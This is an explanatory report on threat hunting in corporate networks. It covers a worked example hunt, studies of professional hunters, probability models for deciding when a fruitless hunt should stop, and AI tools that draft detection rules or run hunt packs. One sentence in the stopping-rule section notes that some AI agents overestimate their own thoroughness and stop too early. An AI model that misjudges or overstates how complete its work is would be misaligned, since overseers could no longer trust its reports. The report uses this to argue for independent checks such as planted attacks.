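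The hunter still needs to find out who was using the warehouse desktop. According to Microsoft, Windows makes a separate record when one account logs on with another account's name and password, and the record includes the account that made the request. On the desktop, that was the warehouse supervisor's ordinary account. Computer logs can't show whether he was in the building. Door records can, but they are personal data the hunter isn't permitted to access, so the responders ask the site manager for them. They show that the supervisor left at six on Friday evening and came back on Monday.

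Somebody else probably controlled his computer from outside, but the door records alone would not clear him, because he could have connected from home. The responders also take over the question of who was in control.

### Closing the hunt

With two days left, the hunter widens the hypothesis. She searches all machines for the command that packed the folders, then for altered tasks. She also looks for remotely started services, which are another way to run a program on a distant machine. Elastic offers similar rules for these. She finds nothing more, so it is less likely that other machines are affected, though still possible.

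TaHiTI allows three verdicts on a hypothesis: proven, disproven and inconclusive. This hypothesis is proven. If Tom had explained all three tasks, "inconclusive" would have been more accurate than "disproven", because 12 servers were sending no task records. Van Os and colleagues also call "disproven" a difficult and risky verdict.

The hunter's report gives the responders two accounts, four machines and a list of times. The people who run the servers get the names of the 60 silent machines, so they can switch on the missing records. The analysts who write detection rules get the query and its first two filters. A rule using the filtered query would have raised 20 alerts in the past month instead of 48,000, few enough for the firm's analysts to check easily.

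### How much could the firm have written down beforehand?

A step counts as fixed in advance if the firm could have written the exact instruction before the hunt began. It counts as chosen from a known list if the options were known but the hunter chose one based on the results. It counts as invented if it was on nobody's list and the hunter thought of it because of what she had found.

| Step | How far could the firm specify it? | Reason |
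|---|---|---|
| Choose the hypothesis | Chosen from a known list | ATT&CK and the bulletin describe the behaviour |
| List the expected records and write the query | Fixed in advance | Microsoft documents the records, and Elastic publishes a query |
| Check which machines send records | Fixed in advance | Every hunt with these records needs the same check |
| Repair the query for older servers | Chosen from a known list | Microsoft documents the logon ID as another way to match records |
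| Remove the management software's tasks | Fixed in advance | The firm knows its account, server and commands |
| Remove the backup tasks | Chosen from a known list | The firm has a list of its software, and the results show which entry matters |
| Ask the head administrator | Fixed in advance | He sees whatever the filters leave |
| List the logons of Tom's account | Chosen from a known list | The account is one of five leads in each record |
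| Ask Tom | Chosen from a known list | The hunter has to judge whether asking would warn an intruder |
| Call the incident responders | Fixed in advance | A suspected breach always requires it |
| See what the tasks ran | Fixed in advance | The same query works for any unexplained task |
| Look for a task file on the label server | Invented in view of the results | It mattered only because of a logon to a server without task records |
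| Find who used Tom's password on the desktop | Chosen from a known list | Windows has a record for this |
| Ask for the door records | Invented in view of the results | They lie outside the firm's computer logs |
| Search for altered tasks and remotely started services | Chosen from a known list | ATT&CK lists related behaviour |

Six of the hunt's steps are fixed, seven come from a list and two are invented. Because the example is constructed, it can't show how common each kind of step is in real hunts, but it does show how their contributions differ. The fixed steps removed more than 99% of the 48,000 tasks, but none of them would have led to the label server.

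Software could handle many of the choices from a list by trying every option. Three tasks with five leads each need only 15 queries. But the number of queries grows quickly with each further pivot, and most return harmless activity that somebody has to interpret. Software can easily list Tom's 611 logons, but recognizing that the three from the warehouse matter more than the rest takes some knowledge of how administrators work. In this case, though, a simple rule to look at the rarest source first would have been enough.

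An experienced forensic investigator might already have had the two invented steps on a list, and the firm can add them to its own after this hunt. The instruction could be "Whenever a suspicious account reaches a machine that sends no task records, examine the machine's task files." As a firm records more hunts this way, its hunters have to invent fewer steps, at least against intruders who keep behaving as before.

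The label server also shows that a series of short, separate tasks would have to preserve earlier findings. The hunter learned on Monday that the server sent no task records and on Thursday that Tom's account had reached it. Neither fact was suspicious alone. A tool that checked the logs on Monday and then stopped could have written the 60 names into a case file. A second tool, starting on Thursday with no memory of Monday's check, would have found the connection only if it had compared each new logon with that file.

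## How do professional hunters work in practice?

Real hunts are often less orderly than the invented one, in which one person had a clear hypothesis, a week to test it and a colleague to phone when a record puzzled her. Researchers have looked closely at real hunts in three small studies, interviewing hunters in two and watching them work in the third.

### Missions with a scope and an end date

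Maxam and Davis interviewed 11 people from hunting teams in two organisations of the US Department of Homeland Security. Four were in leadership, four led teams on site and three were analysts. These teams hunt on other organisations' networks, in engagements they call missions. Ten of the 11 drew a diagram of how a mission runs, and Maxam and Davis merged the drawings and interviews into a single seven-stage process.

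A mission begins when a customer asks for a hunt, sometimes after a warning and sometimes just to check for intruders. The team and the customer then agree which parts of the network to search and for how long. The team gathers intelligence about current attackers and tunes its tools, then spends one to four weeks on site. There it runs two stages side by side, which Maxam and Davis call loops. In the automatic loop, sensors raise alerts when they detect known signs of an attack, such as a hostile address, and analysts triage the alerts. In the manual loop, analysts learn what is normal on the network and look for behaviour that doesn't fit. The mission ends with a report, or with a call to incident responders if the team finds an intruder.

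Many of these teams do not start from a hypothesis. Some write one while planning, some write one after they arrive, and some never do. Eight of the 11 interviewees described baselining, in which the team spends one to three days documenting the network's usual behaviour. This is data-driven hunting, much like the baseline hunts in Bianco's PEAK framework, and it suits teams that have never seen the network. TaHiTI has no such step because it describes only hunts that start from a hypothesis. Baselining takes preparation. One team plugged in its sensors on the first day of a two-week hunt, so it did not have even one ordinary working week of data for comparison. Several teams now send people to install sensors weeks ahead.

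Most of this work is bounded, because its scope and end date are agreed in advance. One leader stressed that a team needs specific objectives: "You're not just trying to find all bad activity." In-house teams hunt continuously, but Maxam and Davis note that they do it in missions of a few days, each built around a hypothesis. The same people can carry what they remember from one mission to the next.

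Seven of the 11 had found an intruder during a mission, and none of the examples they gave came from the automatic loop. This is weaker evidence for human judgement than it looks, because the customer's own SOC may already have run similar alerts and removed the intruders they caught. Maxam and Davis list this explanation among the possible causes, along with alerts that somebody forgot to load and attacks too new for any rule. Nobody knows how many intruders either loop missed.

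The interviewer had once worked as a threat hunter for the department, and six of the 11 interviewees had been his or her peers, subordinates or managers. That may have made them more candid, or more inclined to give the answers a former colleague expected. Maxam and Davis could not check the accounts against internal documents, which are confidential.

### Three ways to start a hunt

Badva, Ramokapane and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 experienced hunters in eight countries for *Unveiling the Hunter-Gatherers*. Seventeen worked for companies that sell hunting to clients, and seven of the 22 worked for the same company. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and asked participants to bring in colleagues, so the sample leans towards large providers.

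Badva and colleagues summarise earlier research that separates proactive from reactive hunting. In proactive hunting, a team uses threat intelligence to form hypotheses and looks for intruders before they do harm. In reactive hunting, the team investigates after an alert has pointed to a threat. Most of the writers in the first section would call this triage or incident response.

The interviews produced a different classification, with three approaches that hunters often mix. Seventeen of the 22 described use-case hunting. The hunter imagines a scenario, such as a theft from the company's mainframe, works out what traces it would leave, builds rules to find them and investigates whatever the rules flag. Seven described intelligence-based hunting, in which they search their own records for file names, addresses or other indicators taken from reports of attacks elsewhere. Six described random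 hunting, which has little or no plan. A hunter might reopen old logs previously judged harmless, or notice something odd while setting up a new client.

Once a use-case hunter has a scenario, or an intelligence-based hunter has a list of indicators, much of the searching follows a procedure that software could run. Hunters use judgement beforehand to choose the scenario, and afterwards to decide whether a match is real. To check a match, they go back to notes on past incidents, look up suspicious files in public databases and ask colleagues whether something looks wrong to them too. Random hunting relies on judgement throughout, but Badva and colleagues do not count how many intruders each approach found, so there is no way to tell whether relying on judgement works better than following a procedure.

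### What gets in the way

All 22 hunters complained of false alarms. One team had a rule that flagged PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands and scripts. When the team asked about the activity, people said nobody used PowerShell, but one senior administrator did. Another hunter worked for a global company where the only person who could explain an alert might have switched off their phone for the weekend.

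Hunters can also miss an intrusion in records they have already reviewed. One hunter recalled dozens of cases in which the records looked harmless until the hunter and the business owner went through them again together and spotted things the system should never do. The owner knew what the system was for, which was not in the logs.

Half of the interviewees had trouble with incomplete or poor data. One expected 30 days of logs and found seven. Another said that log formats change, so rules written for last year's logs may no longer fit. Half struggled to find, train or keep skilled people. Ten mentioned attackers who keep changing their methods, and nine mentioned tight budgets. One consultant complained that employers who cut the time for hunting are in effect telling analysts not to experiment.

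Data was also a problem in a much larger survey, the SANS Institute's 2026 poll of 500 threat hunting practitioners and leaders. Half named the quality or quantity of data as their biggest barrier, up from 34% in 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Data Overtakes Skills as Top Threat Hunting Challenge, SANS Study Find*. A shortage of skilled staff came second at 45%, down from 61% in 2025. Help Net Security's *Half of threat hunters say bad data is their biggest problem* (2026) adds that respondents most often mentioned gaps in the records of cloud systems and user accounts. Replacing the hunter with an AI agent would not fill those gaps.

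### How a hunter's picture of an intrusion forms

Interviews depend on what hunters remember and choose to mention. For *Fuzzy to Clear* (2024), Milani, Starr and colleagues instead watched four experienced hunters from OpenText, a software company that also sells security services. The hunters shared their screens and thought aloud during six one-hour online sessions. The researchers turned their notes into 104 cards and grouped them into 23 themes.

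Professional hunters describe hunting as a process of building and refining mental models, which are simplified pictures of how something works. A hunter needs a model of the client's system, including how the network fits together and what its users normally do. The client has to help with this, because only the client can say which behaviour is acceptable. The hunter also builds a model of the current hunt by arranging the suspicious events found so far into a story.

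In one workflow that the researchers noted, the hunter first looked for the attacker's way in by asking how the login had started, then asked what the attacker had done with that access. The hunter uses the first answer to choose which account or machine to ask about next. One hunter kept a list of risky machines open on the left of the screen, ready to pivot if something suspicious turned up. A new answer can also change the meaning of earlier ones, as the warehouse logons did for Tom's account in the invented hunt.

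The hunters relied heavily on memory. One said "If I remember correctly" while investigating how someone had used a program. Another suspected a mistake while copying numbers from a notes file into the hunting tool. Hunters also looked up codes on the web, and one tried a second search engine when the first gave a poor answer. Some of their expertise is therefore the recall of program names and status codes, which software can store and look up reliably, but their ability to work out what the events mean together is harder to replace.

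When a shift ends, the next hunter usually gets a shared notes file with times and links, and only sometimes a meeting. Hunters tag an event in the tool for their successor only if it may be critical, and they do not record why they dismissed the others. The notes and tags resemble the case file that short AI runs would need, but the lack of recorded reasons is a serious gap, because a clue like the label server's missing records could easily get lost between shifts. A program could record every dismissal and the reason for it with little effort, so software might handle this part of the handover better than people do.

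The sessions probably made hunting look tidier than it is. The hunters mostly replayed old investigations, as they do when training new colleagues, and someone who knows how a case ended can leave out the wrong turns. OpenText chose the participants, who spent most of the time using its product. The sessions were not recorded, to protect clients' data, so other researchers cannot check the notes against them.

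### Checklists and improvisation

Four of Maxam and Davis's interviewees wanted more detailed hunt instructions, and four wanted less detail. Those who wanted more were thinking mainly of new analysts, who might otherwise not know where to begin. With a checklist, a beginner can start by looking for connections on unusual ports and learn to write queries that way. One interviewee who wanted less detail had come across a checklist item about a virtual private network (VPN), a common kind of remote access, on a network that had no VPN, and would have preferred an instruction to look for any remote-access software. On another mission, the team collected so much data that its servers malfunctioned, and following the checklist only made the results more confusing. One organisation lets team leads adapt the process, and an interviewee estimated that they do so 25% to 50% of the time.

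The hunters whom Badva and colleagues interviewed also valued flexibility, because a fixed routine could miss an attacker who had changed methods. The researchers, however, call for industry standards and worry that hunters who are free to improvise may skip planning altogether. Neither study measured whether teams with stricter procedures find more intruders.

Improvisation is becoming more common. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the share of hunting programmes with a formally defined methodology fell from 51% in 2024 to 37% in 2026, while 39% now hunt ad hoc. *SANS 2025 Threat Hunting Survey* (Lemon, 2025) had already reported a slight decline. Lemon, who also wrote the 2026 survey, thinks staffing is the likely reason, because a short-handed team runs whatever hunt its free analyst can manage. In SANS's 2024 survey, 47% of organisations said the people available shaped their choice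 of methodology, up from 21% a year earlier. But complaints about a shortage of skilled staff fell sharply between 2025 and 2026, so staffing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Most teams cannot tell whether improvising hurts their results. Only 40% formally measure whether their hunts work, down from 64% in 2024, according to Help Net Security.

In the 2026 survey, 39% of respondents listed adding AI or machine learning among their main planned improvements, down from 48% in 2025. SANS thinks teams have moved from planning to the harder work of building, but Help Net Security points out that some may have been disappointed by what the tools deliver. A few respondents described using AI agents for hunting while analysts kept making the decisions. Plans are a poor guide to use, and the nearest figures on use cover SOCs in general. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey*, which covers a separate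 SANS survey of 444 security staff, reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

### Is the judgement necessary or customary?

Hunters in these studies followed procedures, or could have, when they installed sensors, loaded indicators, cleaned up logs and ran rules. They relied on judgement to choose what to look for, recognise that something was wrong and decide whom to ask about it. Badva and colleagues conclude that tools alone cannot fully replicate the intuition and creativity this takes. Their interviewees believe this, and experienced hunters' views deserve weight, but none of the three studies gave the same records to a person and a program to see which found more.

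Some of the manual work persists for other reasons. When Maxam and Davis asked how much of the process was automated, the answers ranged from none to about a third. Interviewees blamed a lack of time, staff and technical knowledge. One wanted software to cut baselining from two or three days to five minutes. Two people in senior roles had doubts about automating more. One feared that analysts would come to depend on it, and the other thought that hunting starts where automation ends, a view also found in the SANS papers. Maxam and Davis suggest that visiting teams may think hunting can't be fully automated because automation needs a baseline, and those teams rarely stay long enough to build a good one. A company's own hunters could build one over years.

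The two most common difficulties in those interviews were insufficient automation and telling who is good at hunting. Six of the 11 distrusted certificates as a measure of skill, and interviewees disagreed about whether experience was a better one. Without an agreed measure of skill, it is hard to describe what a good hunter does or to show that a program does it equally well.

The business owner's help in spotting what the hunter had missed is better evidence that people are needed, because the owner knew something that wasn't in the logs. But a bounded tool could also ask the owner a question, stop, and let a second run continue once the answer arrived. It would have to recognise that the question was worth asking, as the hunter did in that case even though the records looked harmless.

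Missions ended on agreed dates, and hunters handed work over between shifts, so none of this work depended on one person pursuing an intruder without a deadline. Knowledge of the network lasted longer. One provider in Badva and colleagues' study assigns each client its own analyst, who gradually learns what is normal there. A series of short AI runs would need some equivalent, such as a maintained description of the network that every run reads before it starts.

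## What does a hunt that finds nothing show, and when should it stop?

A hunt that reaches its agreed end date without finding an intruder produces a null result. Either there was no intruder or the hunters missed one, and the team has to judge how likely each is.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the US Coast Guard (USCG) hunted on the network of an unnamed critical infrastructure organisation at its invitation. They found no evidence of an intruder, but they found many weaknesses that an intruder could have used (CISA and USCG, 2025). Many workstations had administrator accounts with the same password, which never expired and was stored unencrypted in scripts. With permission, the team used these credentials to log in to a workstation and take remote control of another. An ordinary account on an office computer could also reach the part of the network that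 controls physical equipment.

The team could not search for every technique in its plan, partly because records were missing. Workstations did not send their Windows logs to the central store, records of program launches left out the full commands, and the organisation kept logs too briefly for a thorough search of past activity. The team therefore could not check whether anyone had misused the shared administrator passwords. This was the easiest way to move around the network and one of the hardest to rule out, so the hunt was more useful as an inspection than as evidence that nobody had got in.

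### How far a null result lowers suspicion

Suppose a hunter thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody is using a particular technique in her network, and a 60% chance that her hunt would find it if it is there. In 1,000 such networks, the technique would be in use in 100, and hunts would find it in 60 of them. The other 940 hunts would find nothing, even though the technique is in use in 40 of those networks. So if her hunt finds nothing, she should lower her estimate from 10% to 40 in 940, or about 4.3%.

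More generally, if p is the probability that the behaviour is present and d is the probability that the hunt would reveal it, the probability after a null result is:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The numerator of this fraction is the chance that the behaviour is present and the hunt misses it, and the denominator is the chance of a null result whether or not the behaviour is present. When d is low, a null result barely lowers suspicion. If missing logs reduced d to 0.1, suspicion would fall only from 10% to 9.1%.

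An equally powerful, fully independent second hunt would find 24 of the 40 remaining intruders, leaving 16 among 916 networks, or about 1.7%. But if the first hunt missed all 40 because the servers never recorded the activity, a second hunt that relies on the same log will miss them again, and the chance of an intruder stays at 4.3%.

Many repeated searches fall somewhere between these two cases. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and ships listened for 31 days for the beacons on its two flight recorders without hearing either. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how analysts later estimated the chance that the ships would have heard a beacon if they had passed within range. They gave each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash, and the ships a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range.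 The chance of hearing at least one was 92% if the beacons survived or failed independently, and 72% if they always survived or failed together. The analysts settled on 77%.

Both beacons had probably failed. According to Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, the ships had covered the right place and would very likely have heard working beacons. The silence had therefore made the true location look less likely than it was. Stone and his colleagues concluded that they should have estimated the wreck's location and the beacons' condition together.

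A hunter can do this with a log she does not fully trust. Suppose there is a two-in-three chance that the servers record the activity. If they do, her hunt finds it 90% of the time, and if they don't, it never does. Then d is still 0.6, and the first null result still lowers her suspicion to 4.3%. A second identical hunt lowers it only to 3.6%, and further repeats barely help, because nearly all the remaining risk is that the log is broken. She would learn more by testing the log. Her suspicion after the first hunt would drop to 1.1% if the log works and return to 10% if it is broken.

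### The cost of false matches

These calculations assume that the hunter can recognise a malicious event when her query finds one, which is harder when most matches are harmless. Suppose 10 of 100,000 recorded events are malicious. A query finds all 10 but also matches 0.1% of the other 99,990, or about 100 harmless events. The query has perfect recall, but its precision is only 10 in 110, or about 9%. At 15 minutes per match, the hunter needs more than 27 hours to check them all.

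In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about automatic alarms. He imagined a small site that produces a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would have to limit false alarms to about one record in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He doubted that detectors could be that accurate, and expected security officers to start ignoring alarms that were usually false.

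Because malicious events are rare, an all-clear is also less impressive than it looks. At Axelsson's site, a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of the records correctly. A hunting team's all-clears may likewise rarely turn out to be wrong because intruders are rare.

The hunter can save time by narrowing the query, but this may lower d. The drop may be small, because an intrusion often leaves several traces and she needs to recognise only one to start following the rest. A filter that hides every trace is more dangerous. The filter for the management software would have done this if the intruder had taken over that server.

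### Where to search next

Search theory began with the anti-submarine work that the mathematician Bernard Koopman and his colleagues did for the US Navy in the Second World War (Richardson, 1986, *Search Theory*). Its basic problem is how to divide a fixed amount of effort to maximize the chance of finding a hidden object (de Guenin, 1961, *Optimum Distribution of Effort*).

The solution in Koopman (1957) assumes diminishing returns. If the object is in the place being searched, the chance of finding it within z hours is 1 − e^(−Kz), where K measures how fast the search works. Each hour therefore has the same chance of finding an object that the earlier hours missed. If the first hour has a 30% chance of success, the second adds 30% of the remaining 70%, or 21 percentage points.

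A hunter can apply this by choosing the search with the highest chance of discovery per hour, which is p times d divided by the hours the search takes. Ross (1968), in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, credits David Blackwell with proving that this rule minimises the expected time to find an object hidden in one of several boxes. The table applies the rule to three invented hypotheses, assuming that an intruder would use at most one of the methods they describe.

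| Suspected behaviour | p | d | Hours | Chance of discovery per hour | After a fruitless DNS search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data hidden in DNS look-ups | 4% | 50% | 4 | 0.50% | 0.26% |
| Remotely created tasks | 10% | 60% | 20 | 0.30% | 0.31% |
| Secret forwarding of email | 2% | 90% | 12 | 0.15% | 0.15% |

The hunter should start with DNS, even though remote tasks are more likely, because the DNS search is so quick. If she finds nothing, she should check for remote tasks next. A real intruder may use two of these methods at once, so finding no DNS tunnel doesn't necessarily make remote tasks more likely.

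Richardson reports that Stone proved, under fairly general conditions, that if the target stays still, choosing the best next search each time also gives the best overall plan. A hunter would need only an up-to-date list of probabilities, not a long-term plan. This is encouraging for bounded tools, because each run could leave the list in the case file for the next. But the result doesn't account for the overhead of switching between searches, which Richardson lists among the unsolved problems. Hunting has this overhead because every new run starts with working out what the records mean.

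The Air France search shows how failed searches can help later ones. In 2010, searchers relied on a rectangle that oceanographers had said was 95% certain to contain the wreck, and found nothing. Stone and colleagues then produced a map that took account of four unsuccessful searches. The 2011 search started near the map's centre and found the wreck within a week. Stone and colleagues say that using their method to plan the 2010 search could have saved up to a year, though they are judging their own method by a single success.

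### When another hour is not worth it

Another hour of hunting is worthwhile if its chance of finding a threat, multiplied by the loss that finding it would prevent, exceeds the hour's cost.

Suppose that finding the intruder behind the remote tasks would prevent $500,000 of damage, and an hour of hunting costs $100. At first, each hour has a 0.3% chance of success, so it is worth $1,500. If each 20-hour hunt is independent of the others, an hour is worth $638 after one null result, $262 after two, $106 after three and $43 after four. The hunter should stop after the fourth, because another hour would cost more than it is worth.

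With the doubtful log, she should stop after the second hour, when another is worth only $16. Her suspicion is still 3.6%, but repeating the same search will hardly reduce it. She would do better to spend the money on logging, which CISA and the Coast Guard also recommend. So a recommendation to stop doesn't always mean that the network is probably clean.

A hunter who considers only the next step can also stop too early. In one of Ross's examples, an object worth 100 is in one of two boxes, and each look costs 50. There is a 40% chance that it's in the first box, where a look never misses it, and a 60% chance that it's in the second, where a look finds it only 65% of the time. A single look in either box is worth less than it costs. But if the first box is empty, the object must be in the second, and a look there is then worth 65. Looking once in the first box and then, if needed, up to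 twice in the second makes a small expected profit. A hunter may likewise need a search that isn't worth doing on its own but would tell her where to look next. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* finds that, under one condition on the penalty for giving up, it is enough to consider as many steps ahead as there are places to search.

Ross also shows that if the object is certainly in one of the boxes and the reward is large enough compared with the cost, the best plan is to search until it turns up. The Air France searchers were nearly in this situation, since investigators had established that the wreck lay within 40 nautical miles of the plane's last known position.

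A hunter has no such certainty, because there may be no intruder. Ross describes a version of the problem by another mathematician, Chew, in which the object may be in a box where no search can find it. Each failed search of the other boxes makes this more likely, until further searching is no longer worthwhile. The possibility that the network is clean has the same effect on a hunt. Searching until success can therefore make sense when an organisation knows somebody is inside, for example after a ransom note, but a hunt based only on suspicion should eventually stop.

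### Where p and d come from

The value of p is partly a judgement. Stone and colleagues combined three scenarios for the crash, weighted 35%, 35% and 30% after talking to the accident investigators. A hunter can start from how often similar organisations suffer the behaviour and adjust for what she knows about her own. But the choice of p affects the conclusion. If d is 0.6, a null result lowers a p of 1% to 0.4% and a p of 30% to almost 15%. The report should therefore state d separately. A null result multiplies the odds that the behaviour is present by 1 − d, whatever p was, so readers who disagree about p can still use the result.

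The hunter can estimate d by splitting detection into steps and multiplying their probabilities. If 97% of machines send the right records, the store has an 80% chance of still holding them, the query matches 90% of real cases and the hunter recognises 86% of those, then d is about 0.6.

Epidemiologists use the same method to decide whether a country is free of a disease. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to polio in Nigeria. Doctors can detect an infection only if the patient becomes paralysed, which happens in about one case in 200. Somebody then has to report the case, a health worker has to collect a good sample, and a laboratory has to find the virus. The model also includes wastewater tests.

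Nigeria detected no wild polio for 23 months from July 2014. The model gives an 85% probability that the country was free of it at the end of that period, but new cases in July 2016 showed that the virus had been circulating all along. Those cases don't discredit the model, since it left a 15% chance that the virus was still present. By 2020, after another four years without a detection, the probability was 98%, and Nigeria has detected none since. An earlier study did worse, because it put the chance that surveillance would find any remaining virus by the end of 2015 at more than 99%, according to Nightingale and colleagues.

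Estimates of d tend to be too high in other fields as well. Stone and colleagues never gave a sensor more than a 90% chance of success, because in their experience manufacturers' specifications and operators' estimates were usually optimistic. Detecting objects as small as oil drums reassured them that the sonar was working. Similarly, a hunter who comes across a forgotten but harmless script knows that her logs and query are working, at least on that machine.

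Planted attacks provide a better check. Axelsson defines a detector's success rate by testing it on activity known to be an intrusion. A red team could create 20 remote tasks on randomly chosen machines without telling the hunters. If the hunters found 12, the best estimate of d would be 0.6, but with so few tests, d could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.81. A null result would then lower a starting suspicion of 10% to between 2% and 7%. The test also measures d only for the behaviour the red team imitates, and a real intruder may be more careful.

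### Intruders who move, and methods nobody listed

If the hunter searches the finance department on Monday and engineering on Tuesday, an intruder who moves from engineering to finance on Monday night may escape both searches. Stone's result about choosing the best next search does not cover moving targets. According to Richardson, mathematicians could solve only the simplest moving-target problems until around 1980. A moving target is easier for a hunter to find than for a ship, because an intruder who has left a machine may still have left traces in its logs. But d falls if the intruder deletes those logs or changes behaviour to avoid the queries.

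Null results also become less useful with time, because a new intruder may get in. *Combining information from surveys of several species*, on a tapeworm in the Nordic countries, adds a chance of introduction each year to allow for this. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, on polio in Australia, shows that confidence then reaches a ceiling, however many negative results follow. Suppose the firm hunts for remote tasks every month, with d at 0.6 each time, and there is a 2% chance each month that a new intruder starts using them. Suspicion then settles at 3.3% before each hunt and 1.4% after it. More null results will not lower it further, but it will rise if the firm stops hunting. The firm therefore needs to keep hunting indefinitely, though each monthly hunt can end.

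An incomplete list of hypotheses is harder to correct for. Suppose the hunter adds a 5% chance that an intruder is using a method nobody has thought of, which raises the total chance of an intruder to 15%. A null result for remote tasks lowers that total to 9.6%. Even if she could rule out remote tasks completely, 5.6% would remain. Her report should therefore say that she found no malicious remote tasks, not that there is no intruder. Nobody can plant a test for an unimagined method, but the firm could count how many of the intrusions discovered later involved methods that were not on its list.

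### Can someone else decide when to stop?

The network's owner can set the stopping rule before the hunt begins, knowing roughly what an hour costs and what an intrusion would cost. The owner can also set a maximum number of hours. Predicting when the hunter will reach the stopping point is much harder, because p and d change as she works. If she discovers that 60 machines are sending no records, d falls. If she finds a task nobody can explain, p might jump to 30%, and another hour would be worth $4,500.

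Someone else can still apply the rule if the hunter pauses after each search to report these changes and any unfinished trail. A fixed deadline is simpler, but it will sometimes end a search that is still worthwhile. In the example with independent hunts, a limit of two would have ended the work when another hour was worth $262 and cost $100.

The hunter should not be the only judge of how thorough she has been, because if she overestimates d she will stop too soon, as some AI agents do. Planted attacks give the owner an independent check. If the red team hid ten tasks and the hunter declares the search finished after finding four, the owner can reject the null result and send her back to look for the other six.

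## How much of hunting has been turned into bounded tools?

Defenders can keep using a hunter's query after the hunt ends. The firm that searched for remotely created tasks ended up with a query and two filters that would have raised 20 alerts in a month. If the firm runs them every night, software repeats a large part of the hunter's week of work without her. Defenders have been turning hunts into stored queries like this for more than a decade. AI tools now also do some of the related work, such as writing the rule, investigating the matches and filling gaps in the record of an attack.

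### From hunts to stored queries

Bianco's blog post *A Simple Hunting Maturity Model* (2015) describes how hunting teams should develop. Its Hunting Maturity Model (HMM) ranks organisations by the data they collect, the tools they have and, above all, the skill of their analysts.

- HMM0, initial: the organisation relies on alerts and collects little data beyond what the alerts need. *It buys new detection rules and waits for them to fire.*
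- HMM1, minimal: analysts search past records for details from threat reports. *A bulletin lists a hostile address, and an analyst checks whether any machine has contacted it.*
- HMM2, procedural: hunters regularly follow procedures that other people have published. *They list the programs that start automatically on every machine and examine the rarest ones.*
- HMM3, innovative: hunters invent procedures, write them down and repeat them often. *One of them works out how to match each scheduled task to the logon that created it.*
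- HMM4, leading: the organisation also turns every successful procedure into automated detection. *The task query runs each night and raises an alert when it finds something.*

Teams at HMM3 eventually run out of time. If a team has 40 procedures and each takes one working day a month, running them occupies two analysts full-time. Automating the procedures frees those analysts to invent new ones. Bejtlich gave similar advice in a 2011 blog post that *Hunt Evil* quotes.

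Bianco thought in 2015 that HMM2 was the most common level among organisations with active hunting programmes, and he recommended it as a first goal. If he was right, most teams were already following procedures written by others, which are the easiest part of hunting to automate. But he based his estimate on conference talks and conversations, not a survey.

Some hunts would make poor detection rules. Splunk's *Measuring Hunting Success with PEAK* warns that not every technique in ATT&CK suits an alert, and gives the example of alerting each time PowerShell runs. A hunter can review a month of PowerShell commands once and pick out the odd ones, but a rule that fired on every command would produce more alerts than the SOC could handle.

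A rule also keeps only the part of the hunt that the hunter wrote down. Running the task query every night would have flagged the tasks on the file and payroll servers. It would have missed the label server, which sent no task records, and someone would still have had to phone Tom.

### Does automated hunting stop being hunting?

Bianco's 2015 post defines hunting as "manual or machine-assisted" detection, as opposed to automated detection. By that definition alone, the firm's task query stops being hunting once a scheduler runs it, even though the firm is then more likely to catch an intruder.

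Bianco drew the line there because organisations at HMM0 and HMM4 both depend on automation, but those at HMM0 wait for alerts while those at HMM4 keep trying new ideas. He also said that no automated detection product can supply inventiveness, curiosity and agility. To test that claim fairly, a defender would have to count the intruders that a product found with its own hypotheses and that no existing rule would have caught.

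A defender could also measure how much of its hunting has been automated. Splunk recommends counting the detections hunters create or improve, because hunters cannot control whether an intruder is active when they look. It also suggests tracking the incidents those detections later reveal. The count alone would mislead, since a team can raise it by writing rules that never catch anyone. A firm with such records could work out what share of last year's successful hunts now run without a hunter, and a red team could check whether the automated versions still catch the same behaviour. Splunk's article includes no such results.

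### Software that drafts the rules

Turning a finding into a rule takes skill, because the writer has to choose the right log and fields, and filters that keep false alarms down. Many defenders write rules in Sigma, a common format that they can translate for Splunk, Elastic or Microsoft products. *Sigma-Hunter* (Davaslioglu and Kompella, 2026) trained two small language models on published Sigma rules drawn from a collection of 3,635. The models run on local computers, so analysts on disconnected military networks can use them.

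The researchers asked several models to write 188 rules that had been kept out of the training data. Their better-known model scored 4.61 overall without the extra training and 8.17 with it, slightly above the 7.88 of the strongest general-purpose model. The scores measure how well a rule is written, not whether it catches an attack in real logs. Several general-purpose models wrote well-formed rules with weak logic.

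The prompts contained much of the answer: a description of the attack, the log to search, the field names and some sample values. An analyst who can supply all that has already done the hunting. Davaslioglu and Kompella accept this and call the system "not an autonomous deployment system". An analyst must test each draft on past records and adjust its filters before anyone deploys it.

### Hunt packs

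A hunt pack is a prepared set of queries and analysis steps for one kind of suspected behaviour. It covers some of the investigation that follows a match, whereas a detection rule only flags the match. The security company Dropzone AI sells a product built around hunt packs, and all the figures for it come from Dropzone.

Dropzone AI announced its threat hunting agent in March 2026 with more than 250 packs, including one for every ATT&CK technique, according to Help Net Security's *Dropzone AI releases autonomous Threat Hunting agent for continuous SOC detection*. A customer picks a pack, and the agent spends 60 to 90 minutes searching the customer's SIEM, EDR, cloud and account records. It filters out events that look harmless and records its reason for each filter. It then investigates the remaining events and labels each finding urgent, notable or informational. Dropzone says the agent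 reduced 464,000 events to nine findings in one real hunt.

That reduction measures neither recall nor precision. Dropzone did not say how many of the nine findings were malicious, or whether the agent had discarded any malicious events. At the invented firm, two simple filters accounted for most of the reduction from 48,000 tasks to three. Customers would learn more from a test with planted attacks.

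With so many packs, a firm can try all the known techniques and hardly needs to choose among them. Running 250 packs one after another, at 75 minutes each, would take about 13 days. But if every pack produced nine findings, someone would have to read 2,250 of them. The labels would help if the agent assigned them correctly.

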